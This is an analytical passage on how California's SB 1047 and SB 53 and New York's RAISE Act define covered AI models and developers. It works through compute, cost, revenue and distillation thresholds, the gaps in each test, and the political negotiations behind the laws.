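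At 2024 prices, the $10 million floor had almost no independent effect. At 40 percent of an H100's peak, 3 × 10^25 operations take 21 million chip-hours, or about $38 million at $1.80 an hour. The hourly price would have to fall below 47 cents before the floor became the stricter condition. The floor mainly protected small companies in case an agency later lowered the compute threshold.

The final wording also seems to contain a drafting error. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. On a literal reading, someone who spent $50,000 removing a model's refusals would have made neither a covered model nor a derivative. The original developer's duties concerning derivatives would then not have covered the most likely kind of tampering. Legislators can hardly have intended this, because the bill defined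 post-training modification to include fine-tuning and required developers to test for its risks. A court would probably have corrected the error, but a developer defending itself after a disaster would have had good reason to argue for the literal reading.

The bill also left a gap for models just below the compute threshold, because it defined fine-tuning as further training of a *covered* model. If a company took an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25, the total would exceed 10^26, but it's unclear whether anyone would have trained a covered model. The EU's rules leave a similar gap just below 10^25 operations.

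### Who could change which number

The final bill required the state's existing Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency had to consider the amount of compute used to develop models identified as reasonably likely to cause a critical harm, similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation. If the agency issued no regulations, the original thresholds would stay in force.

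The dollar amounts were different. They would rise each year with California's consumer price index, and otherwise only the legislature could change them.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two sensible reasons for making the compute figures adjustable. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, or models at 10^26 might prove harmless, and testing them would waste the regulator's time once models a thousand times larger existed. The committee also noted that, because the $100 million cost figure was fixed, the legislature might have to act if 10^26 operations came to cost less than that and such models turned out to be dangerous.

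According to the figures in the table, this would have happened before the agency could issue its first update. By January 2027, $100 million would have bought about 2 × 10^26 operations. The agency could then have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 without covering any more models, because every model below 2 × 10^26 would have failed the cost test. It could still have raised the threshold. So, at least for newly trained models, the power meant to let California respond to dangerous smaller models could in practice only have narrowed the law's coverage.

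This drawback came from reassuring companies, which worried that a regulator would gradually extend the bill to them. A floor that no regulator could lower convincingly addressed that worry.

### The argument over small companies, open models and universities

Supporters had the stronger argument about who would owe duties directly. A start-up that spent $20 million on a training run fell far below the cost threshold, as did any university. A company that spent $9 million fine-tuning someone else's model did not count as a developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the covered models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". thezvi had no sympathy for anyone who could spend over $100 million on compute and still claim to be small.

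The one exception was a young company with large investments and no sales. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so it would have covered such a company if it spent $150 million on a single run. The company would be small by revenue but not by spending, and it could probably afford a safety team, since one would cost little compared with the compute.

The opponents' more serious argument was that the bill could harm start-ups and academics indirectly. Most of them don't train frontier models, but many build on open ones that large companies release. If the bill made those companies hesitate to release models, small users would lose access even though the bill didn't cover them. The cost test didn't address this risk, because it exempted the people who download a model but not the company that publishes it. The trade associations that opposed the bill, including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and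 the Chamber of Commerce, could therefore accept every figure in the definition and still object.

It is hard to say how large this effect would have been. At the time, no open model was known to exceed the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was well below it, so the concern was about its successors. A developer that took reasonable care could have published them, unless there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A cautious company might still have kept a model private because it couldn't predict how a court would interpret "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". Supporters showed that the definition excluded small developers, but neither they nor opponents could show whether it would hurt small users.

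The sponsors took the concern seriously. Calvin presented the $10 million floor as protection for the open-source ecosystem. To support open-source and academic researchers who lacked access to large machines, the amendments also moved CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, to the University of California.

### The veto and the problem of small, dangerous models

Governor Newsom (2024) objected to the definition in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so.

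He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it held large models to strict standards even for the most basic functions. The law firm Foley had also noticed that SB 1047 didn't consider how a model was used, and contrasted it with a Colorado bill that regulated models by business sector or application.

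Newsom agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified. He wanted such a law to be based on evidence about what systems could do and to keep pace with the technology.

He was right about how the bill treated small models. A model trained with 10^24 operations to design viruses would have been exempt, however dangerous it was. SB 1047 borrowed Executive Order 14110's general threshold and much of its definition of a computing cluster, but not its much lower threshold for biological models. The bill's only provision for smaller models would have protected whistleblowers who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any of their employer's models, but only if the employer also had a covered model.

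Newsom's objection would have been weaker against the version the Senate passed in May, which covered some smaller models if they performed as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The Assembly removed that provision after complaints that the bill reached too far. Even the Senate version wouldn't have fully answered Newsom, because a model that was excellent at virology and useless at everything else would have scored badly on general benchmarks.

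His two complaints are also difficult to reconcile. A law that covers small specialised models has to reach many more developers, including universities and start-ups, which could curtail the innovation he wanted to protect. A capability test can limit this effect by covering only the dangerous models, but someone still has to test all the models to find out which ones are dangerous. In his message, he didn't propose a test or say who would apply it.

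thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, answered the complaint about deployment. A legislature can require companies to develop powerful systems safely, he argued, or it can let them develop the systems unsafely and then restrict what people do with them. He thought the second approach hopeless, because nobody could enforce the restrictions on users, let alone on the systems.

For the harms in this bill, that reply is mostly convincing. The same model can summarise a company's emails or help a terrorist, so we can't tell much about the danger from where the company uses it. Deployment matters far more for harms such as discrimination in hiring, which SB 1047 didn't try to address. But the reply doesn't address the gap for small models. A law could require safe development and still use a better test than size and cost to decide who must comply.

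Supporters could more reasonably argue that a law that misses some dangerous models is better than none. According to Legal Dive, Wiener responded that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Newsom showed that the definition was incomplete, but every compute test is incomplete to some degree. How much it would have missed depends on how closely compute tracks dangerous capability, and Newsom gave no evidence on that in his veto message. He also didn't explain why the gap was a reason to exempt the largest models too, instead of signing the bill and adding a second law for small ones. The working group he formed after the veto had to consider again which test to use.

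## California's SB 53: a compute line for models and a revenue line for companies

The working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Senator Wiener drew on the report to expand SB 53, which he had introduced that January. As enacted, SB 53 sets a compute threshold for models and a revenue threshold for companies, although the working group had been lukewarm about the first kind of threshold and had advised against the second.

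### The working group's advice on thresholds

The working group noted that thresholds differ in how early a developer can tell they apply, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It agreed with earlier researchers that no single metric suits every purpose, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

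One family of metrics measures what goes into a model, such as money, data or compute. The group thought training compute might still be the best of these, because dataset size and monetary cost are difficult to compare between developers. But it wrote that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find companies that may deserve more scrutiny. Heim and Koessler had recommended something similar a year earlier.

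The group was more critical of thresholds based on the developer. It argued that a test of company size may miss small companies, which can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Such a test may also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The group therefore cautioned against "customary developer-level metrics" that ignore how the AI industry works. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations quoted these two reasons in a letter reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis from 11 September.

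The group didn't settle on a combination of metrics. It cited the EU's AI Act, with its designation criteria and scientific panel, as an example of flexibility. It wanted lawmakers to be able to update the numbers and replace the metrics, whichever ones they chose at first.

### From a cost test to a revenue test

In its early form, SB 53 only protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 27 March version, says the bill defined a "developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model using compute that cost at least $100 million. SB 1047 had required both this cost and 10^26 operations. The early SB 53 kept only the cost threshold, which would exempt larger and larger models as compute got cheaper.

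The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, made a similar point in a letter reprinted in *SB 53* (2025), a September floor analysis from the California Legislature. The group called the $100 million figure arbitrary and said it did not account for the changing cost of compute. It also warned that the test could cover harmless systems and miss smaller, riskier ones, and asked for a threshold based on capabilities, deployment and use.

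By 8 July, Wiener had added most of what the law is now known for, including published safety plans and incident reports. These duties applied to a "large developer", which then meant anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition had no cost or revenue test.

Eight days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a second condition, annual gross revenue of more than $100 million. It took the figure from a transparency framework Anthropic had published on 7 July. The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the working group's concern that compute alone was an imperfect way to decide whom to cover.

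This was an odd use of the group's report, because the committee addressed the group's doubts about the compute test by adding a revenue test, which the group liked even less. Requiring companies to meet both tests removed one of the group's objections to developer-level thresholds, since a huge company in another industry is exempt unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. But it strengthened the other objection, since a small company can now avoid the heaviest duties even after crossing the compute threshold.

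The committee's amendments apparently also deleted a proposed finding that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars. If that were reliably true, the revenue test would be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler put the cost of such a run at about $70 million in 2024, and on the trend they cite, it would fall below $20 million by 2028. The revenue test will become more important for protecting small companies as more of them can afford to cross the compute threshold.

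By 2 September, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, but doesn't explain why legislators chose that figure. A company charging $20 a month would need about 2.1 million subscribers for a full year to earn that much from subscriptions, compared with about 420,000 for the July threshold.

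### The amendments of 5 September

Three days later, legislators split the bill's requirements into two tiers. Until then, a company below the revenue threshold had not counted as a large developer, so it would have been exempt from the safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports. The new version applied lighter duties to every company above the compute threshold, and heavier ones only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue. Compared with the July bill, the final law is easier on companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but stricter on those below $100 million.

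The amendments also limited the law's duties to models above 10^26 operations. In the July version, the two tests only determined which companies were covered. A covered company's safety plan had to explain how, if at all, the company excluded any of its foundation models on the grounds that they posed no material catastrophic risk.

Suppose a large company trains its main model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then distils it into a small one with 5 × 10^24 that performs nearly as well. Under the July bill, the company would have had to either include the small model in its safety plan or explain how it decided to leave it out. Under the final law, it apparently has to do neither. The law encourages companies to report critical incidents involving smaller foundation models but doesn't require it. SB 53 has a company-level test, but legislators gave up one of the main advantages of such a test,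 which is that the law can cover everything the company builds.

Finally, the amendments removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The Attorney General could have switched to metrics based on capabilities or financial resources, but the definition could have covered only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the July bill required a report to the legislature and prohibited covering them without a new law.

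Even with this power, the Attorney General could not have responded to a dangerous model from a small start-up. The power would have been more useful for covering a rich company that matched the leading models using, for example, 8 × 10^25 operations. Now only the legislature can bring such a company within the law.

The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill without further amendments.

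### The enacted definitions

The law builds up its scope from four terms:

- A **foundation model** is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A **frontier developer** is a person, which can be a company, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has itself used or intends to use that much compute on it.
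- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Under SB 53, a model designed only for proteins isn't a foundation model, even if its developer uses 10^27 operations to train it. The law therefore doesn't address Newsom's criticism that SB 1047 ignored small, specialised models. A small model for designing viruses would be exempt both because it is small and because it isn't general.

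The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the definitions. If a company uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 left unclear whether to add these figures together.

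The definition is much less detailed than the European Commission's annex on counting. It doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded samples or failed experiments. It includes reinforcement learning without specifying whether this covers the model's attempts at each task or only the updates to its parameters, so two developers could reasonably get quite different totals. It also has no margin of error like the EU's 30 percent.

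**Fine-tuning someone else's model.** Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that another company trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it with 10^22. The modified model's compute total includes the original training, so it is probably a frontier model too. But the start-up isn't a frontier developer, because it hasn't used 10^26 operations itself. It would become one if it used another 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train the model further.

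This protects small companies that build on large open models, and they can apply the rule without knowing how much compute the original developer used. It also leaves a gap like those in the EU's rules and SB 1047, because two unrelated companies can together take a model past the threshold without either becoming a frontier developer.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the law to state that a developer isn't responsible for its model once unaffiliated parties have substantially modified it, but legislators didn't add this. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its" frontier models, and it is unclear whether that includes a copy that an unaffiliated party has fine-tuned.

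**When a company becomes a frontier developer.** The words "intends to use" let the law apply from the start of training. A company that begins a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* advises that a company remains subject to the duties for that model even if its later use of compute falls below the threshold.

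A company's revenue is counted together with that of its affiliates, which are companies linked to it by control, such as its parent, its subsidiaries, or another subsidiary of the same parent. An investor with a 15 percent stake and no control normally wouldn't be an affiliate, so a start-up could receive billions from a large technology company without having to count that company's revenue.

The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A company that releases its first product in January 2026 and earns $3 billion from it that year stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2027.

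### Duties in each tier

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

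| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties for large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan ("frontier AI framework") | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
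| Risks from internal use | None | Send summaries of assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same for statements about following the safety plan |
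| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff responsible for managing these risks, and no rules that silence them | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the law's main penalty provision | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the penalty in the last row as applying when a *large* frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own safety plan. The Assembly committee's September analysis also mentions only large developers. A smaller company that never publishes its transparency report therefore breaks the law but doesn't seem to face this fine. Whistleblower protection is in a separate part of the law, in the state's Labor Code.

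Under SB 53, compute and revenue determine who is covered, and capability matters only after that. A large frontier developer's safety plan must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Considering capability after compute roughly follows Heim and Koessler's advice, except that the developer, rather than the state, sets the capability thresholds.

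### The argument over testing the company

One good reason to set a revenue threshold for companies is that much of what SB 53 requires concerns how a company is run. A safety plan has to cover how the company protects unreleased parameters from theft, who inside the company ensures that staff follow the plan, and how the company responds to incidents. These arrangements usually apply across a company's models and matter before any particular model is released, so it makes sense to ask whether the company is big enough to need them and to pay for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment discusses this approach, called entity-based regulation.

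A company-level test also limits the damage from an outdated compute threshold. If training a model with 10^26 operations becomes routine, a law with only a compute test would impose its full duties on many start-ups. Under SB 53, those start-ups would only have to publish a short report and meet a few other duties, and the legislature would have more time to revise the threshold.

Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason, writing that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. It also had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic expected the law to apply to its own models but said it already did most of what SB 53 required, so it would have to change relatively little, while the law would prevent its large competitors from doing less.

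The main objection is that revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a company's models are. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited the working group's warning. Taken literally, their proposal would have extended the full duties to small companies. Their example, DeepSeek, was also weaker than it looks, because the company became known for training capable models with relatively little compute. The compute threshold might well have excluded its models even if SB 53 had no revenue test.

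A better example would be a company that has raised $3 billion, employs leading researchers, and has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations that it doesn't plan to sell for several years. The company could afford a safety plan, and its model might be as dangerous as any other. But because its revenue is close to zero, it would be in the same tier as a start-up that barely crossed the compute threshold.

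Supporters of the law can reply that this laboratory must still report critical incidents, and that it can't mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who warn the authorities. These duties are useful, particularly the whistleblower protections, because they can expose a problem without relying on the company's management.

But the reply is weakest for this kind of laboratory. A company must publish the short transparency report only when it makes a frontier model available to others, and only large frontier developers must send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The laboratory could therefore use a very powerful model internally for years and, unless a critical incident occurred, the state might not learn about it from the company. Even if the laboratory released the model, its report would have to list the supported languages but wouldn't have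 to say whether anyone had tested the model for help with weapons.

Legislators could have reduced this problem without burdening ordinary start-ups by setting the upper tier at either $500 million in revenue or some large amount of annual spending on AI development. A company that spends $500 million a year on AI can afford to write a safety plan, whether the money comes from customers or investors. Spending is somewhat harder to verify than revenue because companies would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI development, but their accountants could make a reasonable estimate, which would need to be precise only near the threshold.

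The gap may affect few companies. Training at this scale is expensive enough that most companies doing it probably want to sell the result soon, and a successful product can push revenue past $500 million within a year or two. The revenue test is therefore a reasonable way to spare small companies, but it does a poor job of identifying dangerous ones, and the lower tier only partly makes up for that.

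### The annual review

The law replaced the Attorney General's power with advice from the California Department of Technology. The department's first yearly recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, cover the definitions of a frontier model and of both classes of developer. The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community. The other criteria it must consider closely match the properties the working group used to compare thresholds.

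*California’s SB 53*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that only the legislature can put the recommendations into effect. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Newsom signed it in late September, and it took effect the following January. On the same schedule, a change recommended at the end of 2026 would apply from January 2028. The working group wanted a way to update both numbers and metrics because the technology changes so quickly, and the review only partly provides one.

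It is also uncertain whether any change would raise or lower the compute threshold. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee mentioned more efficient training, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and expected the department to be able to recommend criteria based on capabilities. But under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the review is meant to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If leading developers use far more than 10^26 operations, this wording suggests raising the threshold, even if models near the current threshold remain dangerous.

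The definition of "frontier developer" is likewise meant to apply to developers who are themselves at the frontier, so the department could recommend excluding a company that trained one frontier model years ago and has since fallen behind. The enacted definition has no such exception.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes the upper tier's aim as covering "well-resourced" frontier developers. The current test excludes a laboratory with $3 billion in the bank and no revenue, even though it is well-resourced by any ordinary standard. The department would therefore have good grounds to recommend a test that also considers funding or spending, which would not change the law's purpose.

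None of these recommendations had appeared by August 2026. The state's register of required reports (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed the first as due on 1 January 2027 and showed nothing filed.

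## New York's RAISE Act and the spread of California's definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The State Senate voted 58 to 1 for the bill, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The Act borrowed its main cost test from SB 1047 and added a clause on distilled models, which SB 53 doesn't have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators had agreed to replace its definitions with California's.

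### The definitions passed in June 2025

The text that the legislature passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gave two ways for a model to count as a frontier model:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, and the compute cost more than $100 million.
- Its developer produced it by distilling a model of that kind, and the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

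New York's test for models trained from scratch is nearly the same as SB 1047's, but its pricing method is slightly more definite. SB 1047 used average market prices for cloud compute, while New York used average *published* prices in the United States. New York also counted only the compute for the "final training run", so developers did not have to add up failed runs and small experiments.

The Act didn't define a final training run. Suppose a company pre-trained a model for $96 million and then spent $10 million on reinforcement learning. That could count as one run costing $106 million, or as two runs, with the final one costing $10 million. The second reading would exempt almost every modern model, so a court would probably reject it, but a company could still argue that the wording supports it.

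The Act's duties applied to a "large developer", meaning a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that trained a frontier model from scratch automatically met the spending threshold, because that model alone had cost more than $100 million. The threshold could exempt only companies whose frontier models were all distilled from someone else's.

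These definitions were broader than SB 53's in two respects. They applied to any AI model, whereas SB 53 applies only to foundation models, so they would have covered a protein-design model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million. They also treated a company's own use of a model as deployment, apart from uses such as development and testing. A laboratory that kept a powerful model for internal work would therefore have had to publish a safety protocol before using it.

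The bill's definitions were narrower in another respect, because a company became a large developer only once it had trained a frontier model. Earlier versions had required anyone planning a first frontier model to write a safety protocol before training started, but legislators dropped this requirement on 9 June, three days before the vote. A newcomer still had to comply before deploying its model, but not while training it.

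Under the RAISE Act, accredited colleges and universities were not large developers "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. A university that trained a frontier model for research was exempt, but if it also sold access to the model, it could hardly have relied on the exemption for that business. If a university or anyone else sold the model itself and transferred all the intellectual property rights, the buyer became the large developer. Very few universities can spend $100 million on compute, so the exemption probably did more to reassure universities than to limit the law.

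### What the distillation clause would have caught

New York's clause covered a distilled model because of how its developer made it, even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, on the news site Transformer, that the clause was meant to keep companies like China's DeepSeek within the law, since DeepSeek had reportedly used distillation to train its models.

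The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The definition therefore depended on capability as well as training method, but the Act named no benchmark for comparing capabilities. A developer could have argued that its small model wasn't similar because it matched the larger one at coding but was much worse at biology. The Act also set no minimum share of training data that had to come from the larger model. Many models are trained on web pages that include some chatbot-written text, and only the requirement of similar capabilities would have excluded them from the definition.

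The distillation clause changed during passage. As introduced on 27 March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) treated every model distilled from a qualifying parent as a frontier model, however little it cost. The $5 million figure appeared in the definition of a large developer, which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that. A revised version on the New York State Senate website kept both provisions. The final version moved the $5 million figure into the distillation clause. Open States, a legislative database, dates the revised version to 3 June and the final version to 9 June.

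The move exempted cheap models. Under the March text, a large developer that distilled its main model into a phone-sized version for $200,000 would have had to write protocols for both models, while the final text required them only for the main one.

At the prices used earlier for SB 1047 ($1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its peak), $5 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations. The clause would have produced these results in 2024:

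| Distilled model | Operations | Compute cost | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | $0.9 million | No |
| 70 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^24 | $5.3 million | Yes |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | $7.9 million | Yes |

All three models fall below even the EU's threshold, so none of the compute tests in the five instruments for general-purpose frontier models would cover them. But the $5 million floor, like SB 1047's cost test, exempts larger models as compute gets cheaper. If prices follow the trend used for SB 1047, $5 million buys about 7.7 × 10^24 operations by 2026, and all three models become exempt.

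The floor also seems to have left out the cost of generating training data with the parent model, which can be the most expensive part of distillation. Generating 15 trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter parent takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or roughly $15 million at the same prices. This happens before the small model's final training run, so it probably didn't count. The European Commission's rules, by contrast, seem to include data generation when the data is private.

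The clause would have worked best against companies that distil their own frontier models. Such a company was already a large developer, and the clause would have extended the company's duties to a small model that might be nearly as dangerous as the large one. SB 53 apparently does not cover the small model.

The distillation clause was much weaker against the kind of company it was reportedly written for. A company that only distilled other people's models had to spend more than $100 million in total before it became a large developer. At $6 million per model, the Act would not have covered it until its seventeenth distilled frontier model. The parent model also had to have cost more than $100 million and taken more than 10^26 operations, and its owner might keep those figures secret. Because the clause required a parent trained from scratch, it did not cover a model distilled from another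 distilled model.

So DeepSeek might well have been exempt even under the June text. A simple fix would have been to apply the $100 million total only to companies that hadn't distilled a frontier model, though the law would then have covered some fairly small start-ups.

### How California's definition replaced New York's

The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025. Two days later, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had crossed out the entire text and substituted a near copy of SB 53. Under her draft, the main duties would apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers accepted her changes.

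The technology industry had been lobbying against the bill for months. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named NetChoice, a trade association, and the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs. Alphabet and Meta had also concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the Act with Assembly Member Alex Bores, told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists put a lot of pressure on the negotiations.

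Opponents mainly argued for uniformity. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed in an advertisement that the Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Its spokesman told WRVO (2025), a public radio station, that the group wanted a consistent national framework. Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, was more conciliatory. In Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), she said that if New York adopted a framework similar to California's, the two states would have "created a national standard".

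Hochul gave a different reason in her approval memo, objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

That complaint fits some of the duties better than the definitions, which used many specific numbers. It is partly fair to the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", and a revenue test is easier to apply than an estimate of market prices for compute. But if imprecision had been the only problem, the governor could have asked for a clearer cost test.

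The case for uniformity is stronger, though it applies more to duties than to scope. Having to write two different safety plans and meet two reporting deadlines is a real extra burden. But if the duties match, a company already covered in California faces no added burden when New York also covers other companies. A wider New York definition would have mattered mostly to companies that California's main duties don't apply to, such as a laboratory with billions in investment and almost no sales. Those companies and their investors had the most to gain from a matching revenue test.

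The RAISE Act's sponsors wanted SB 53 to be a minimum that other states could exceed. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, more detailed safety plans and a new state office, but lost the test based on the cost of compute. Gounardes later said of California's approach, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

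One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that leaving out the distillation clause "let China off the hook". City & State noted that the test based on compute cost would also have covered Chinese companies, which generally have less revenue. The point about revenue is only partly right, because SB 53's revenue test includes affiliates, so a laboratory owned by a large Chinese technology group would have to count the group's revenue. An independent laboratory that trains efficient models with fewer than 10^26 operations is outside the new text whatever it earns. The removal of the distillation clause therefore affects that laboratory more than the new revenue test does, though the clause would have applied only if the laboratory had spent enough.

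Samuels welcomed the coordination between the states in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*. Lapowsky's sources had said that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording, and that Hochul's first draft went further than the group had asked.

### The old and new text compared

Hochul signed the June text unchanged on 19 December, and the agreed replacement followed as a separate bill, S8828. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that the Assembly passed it on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so the June definitions appear to have been in force for eight days.

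The replacement, in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the whole of the original article and starts again:

| | Passed June 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any AI model | Foundation model: broad data, general output, adaptable to many tasks |
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Later training | Not mentioned | Includes the developer's fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
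| Cost test for a model | More than $100 million | None |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million if the parent qualifies | No separate rule |
| Company with the main duties | Has trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total | Frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the preceding calendar year |
| Company with lighter duties | None | Any other frontier developer |
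| When a developer is covered | Once it has trained a frontier model | Once it has begun to train one |
| Buyer of all rights in a model | Becomes the large developer | No rule |
| Universities | Accredited ones, for academic research | Accredited ones in New York, for academic research on AI models |

The RAISE Act no longer includes the distillation clause, the $100 million model test or the total-spending test. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations, and using that much compute would defeat much of the purpose of distillation.

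One possible exception is a small model made by cutting parts out of a large one and retraining what is left. The amended text counts the original training as well as later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", so the large model's training compute could arguably count toward the small model's total. It wouldn't count if the small model were instead trained from scratch on the large model's answers, even though the result might be equally capable.

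Law-firm summaries are an unreliable guide to the original definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) combines the June spending test, the lower fines and new office from the December deal, and an audit requirement that legislators had removed before the vote. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes the original as requiring more than $5 million in spending on a single model, which was true of the bill in March and early June 2025 but not of the version that passed. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* has the right figures.

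Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment narrows the group of developers with the heaviest duties. It does exclude laboratories with little revenue, but it also adds developers by removing the cost test. On the price trend used earlier, $100 million will buy about 2 × 10^26 operations by January 2027. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost about $75 million and would be a frontier model under the amended text but not under the June text. If its developer earns $2 billion a year, the full duties apply. If the developer earns $40 million, it has to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents.

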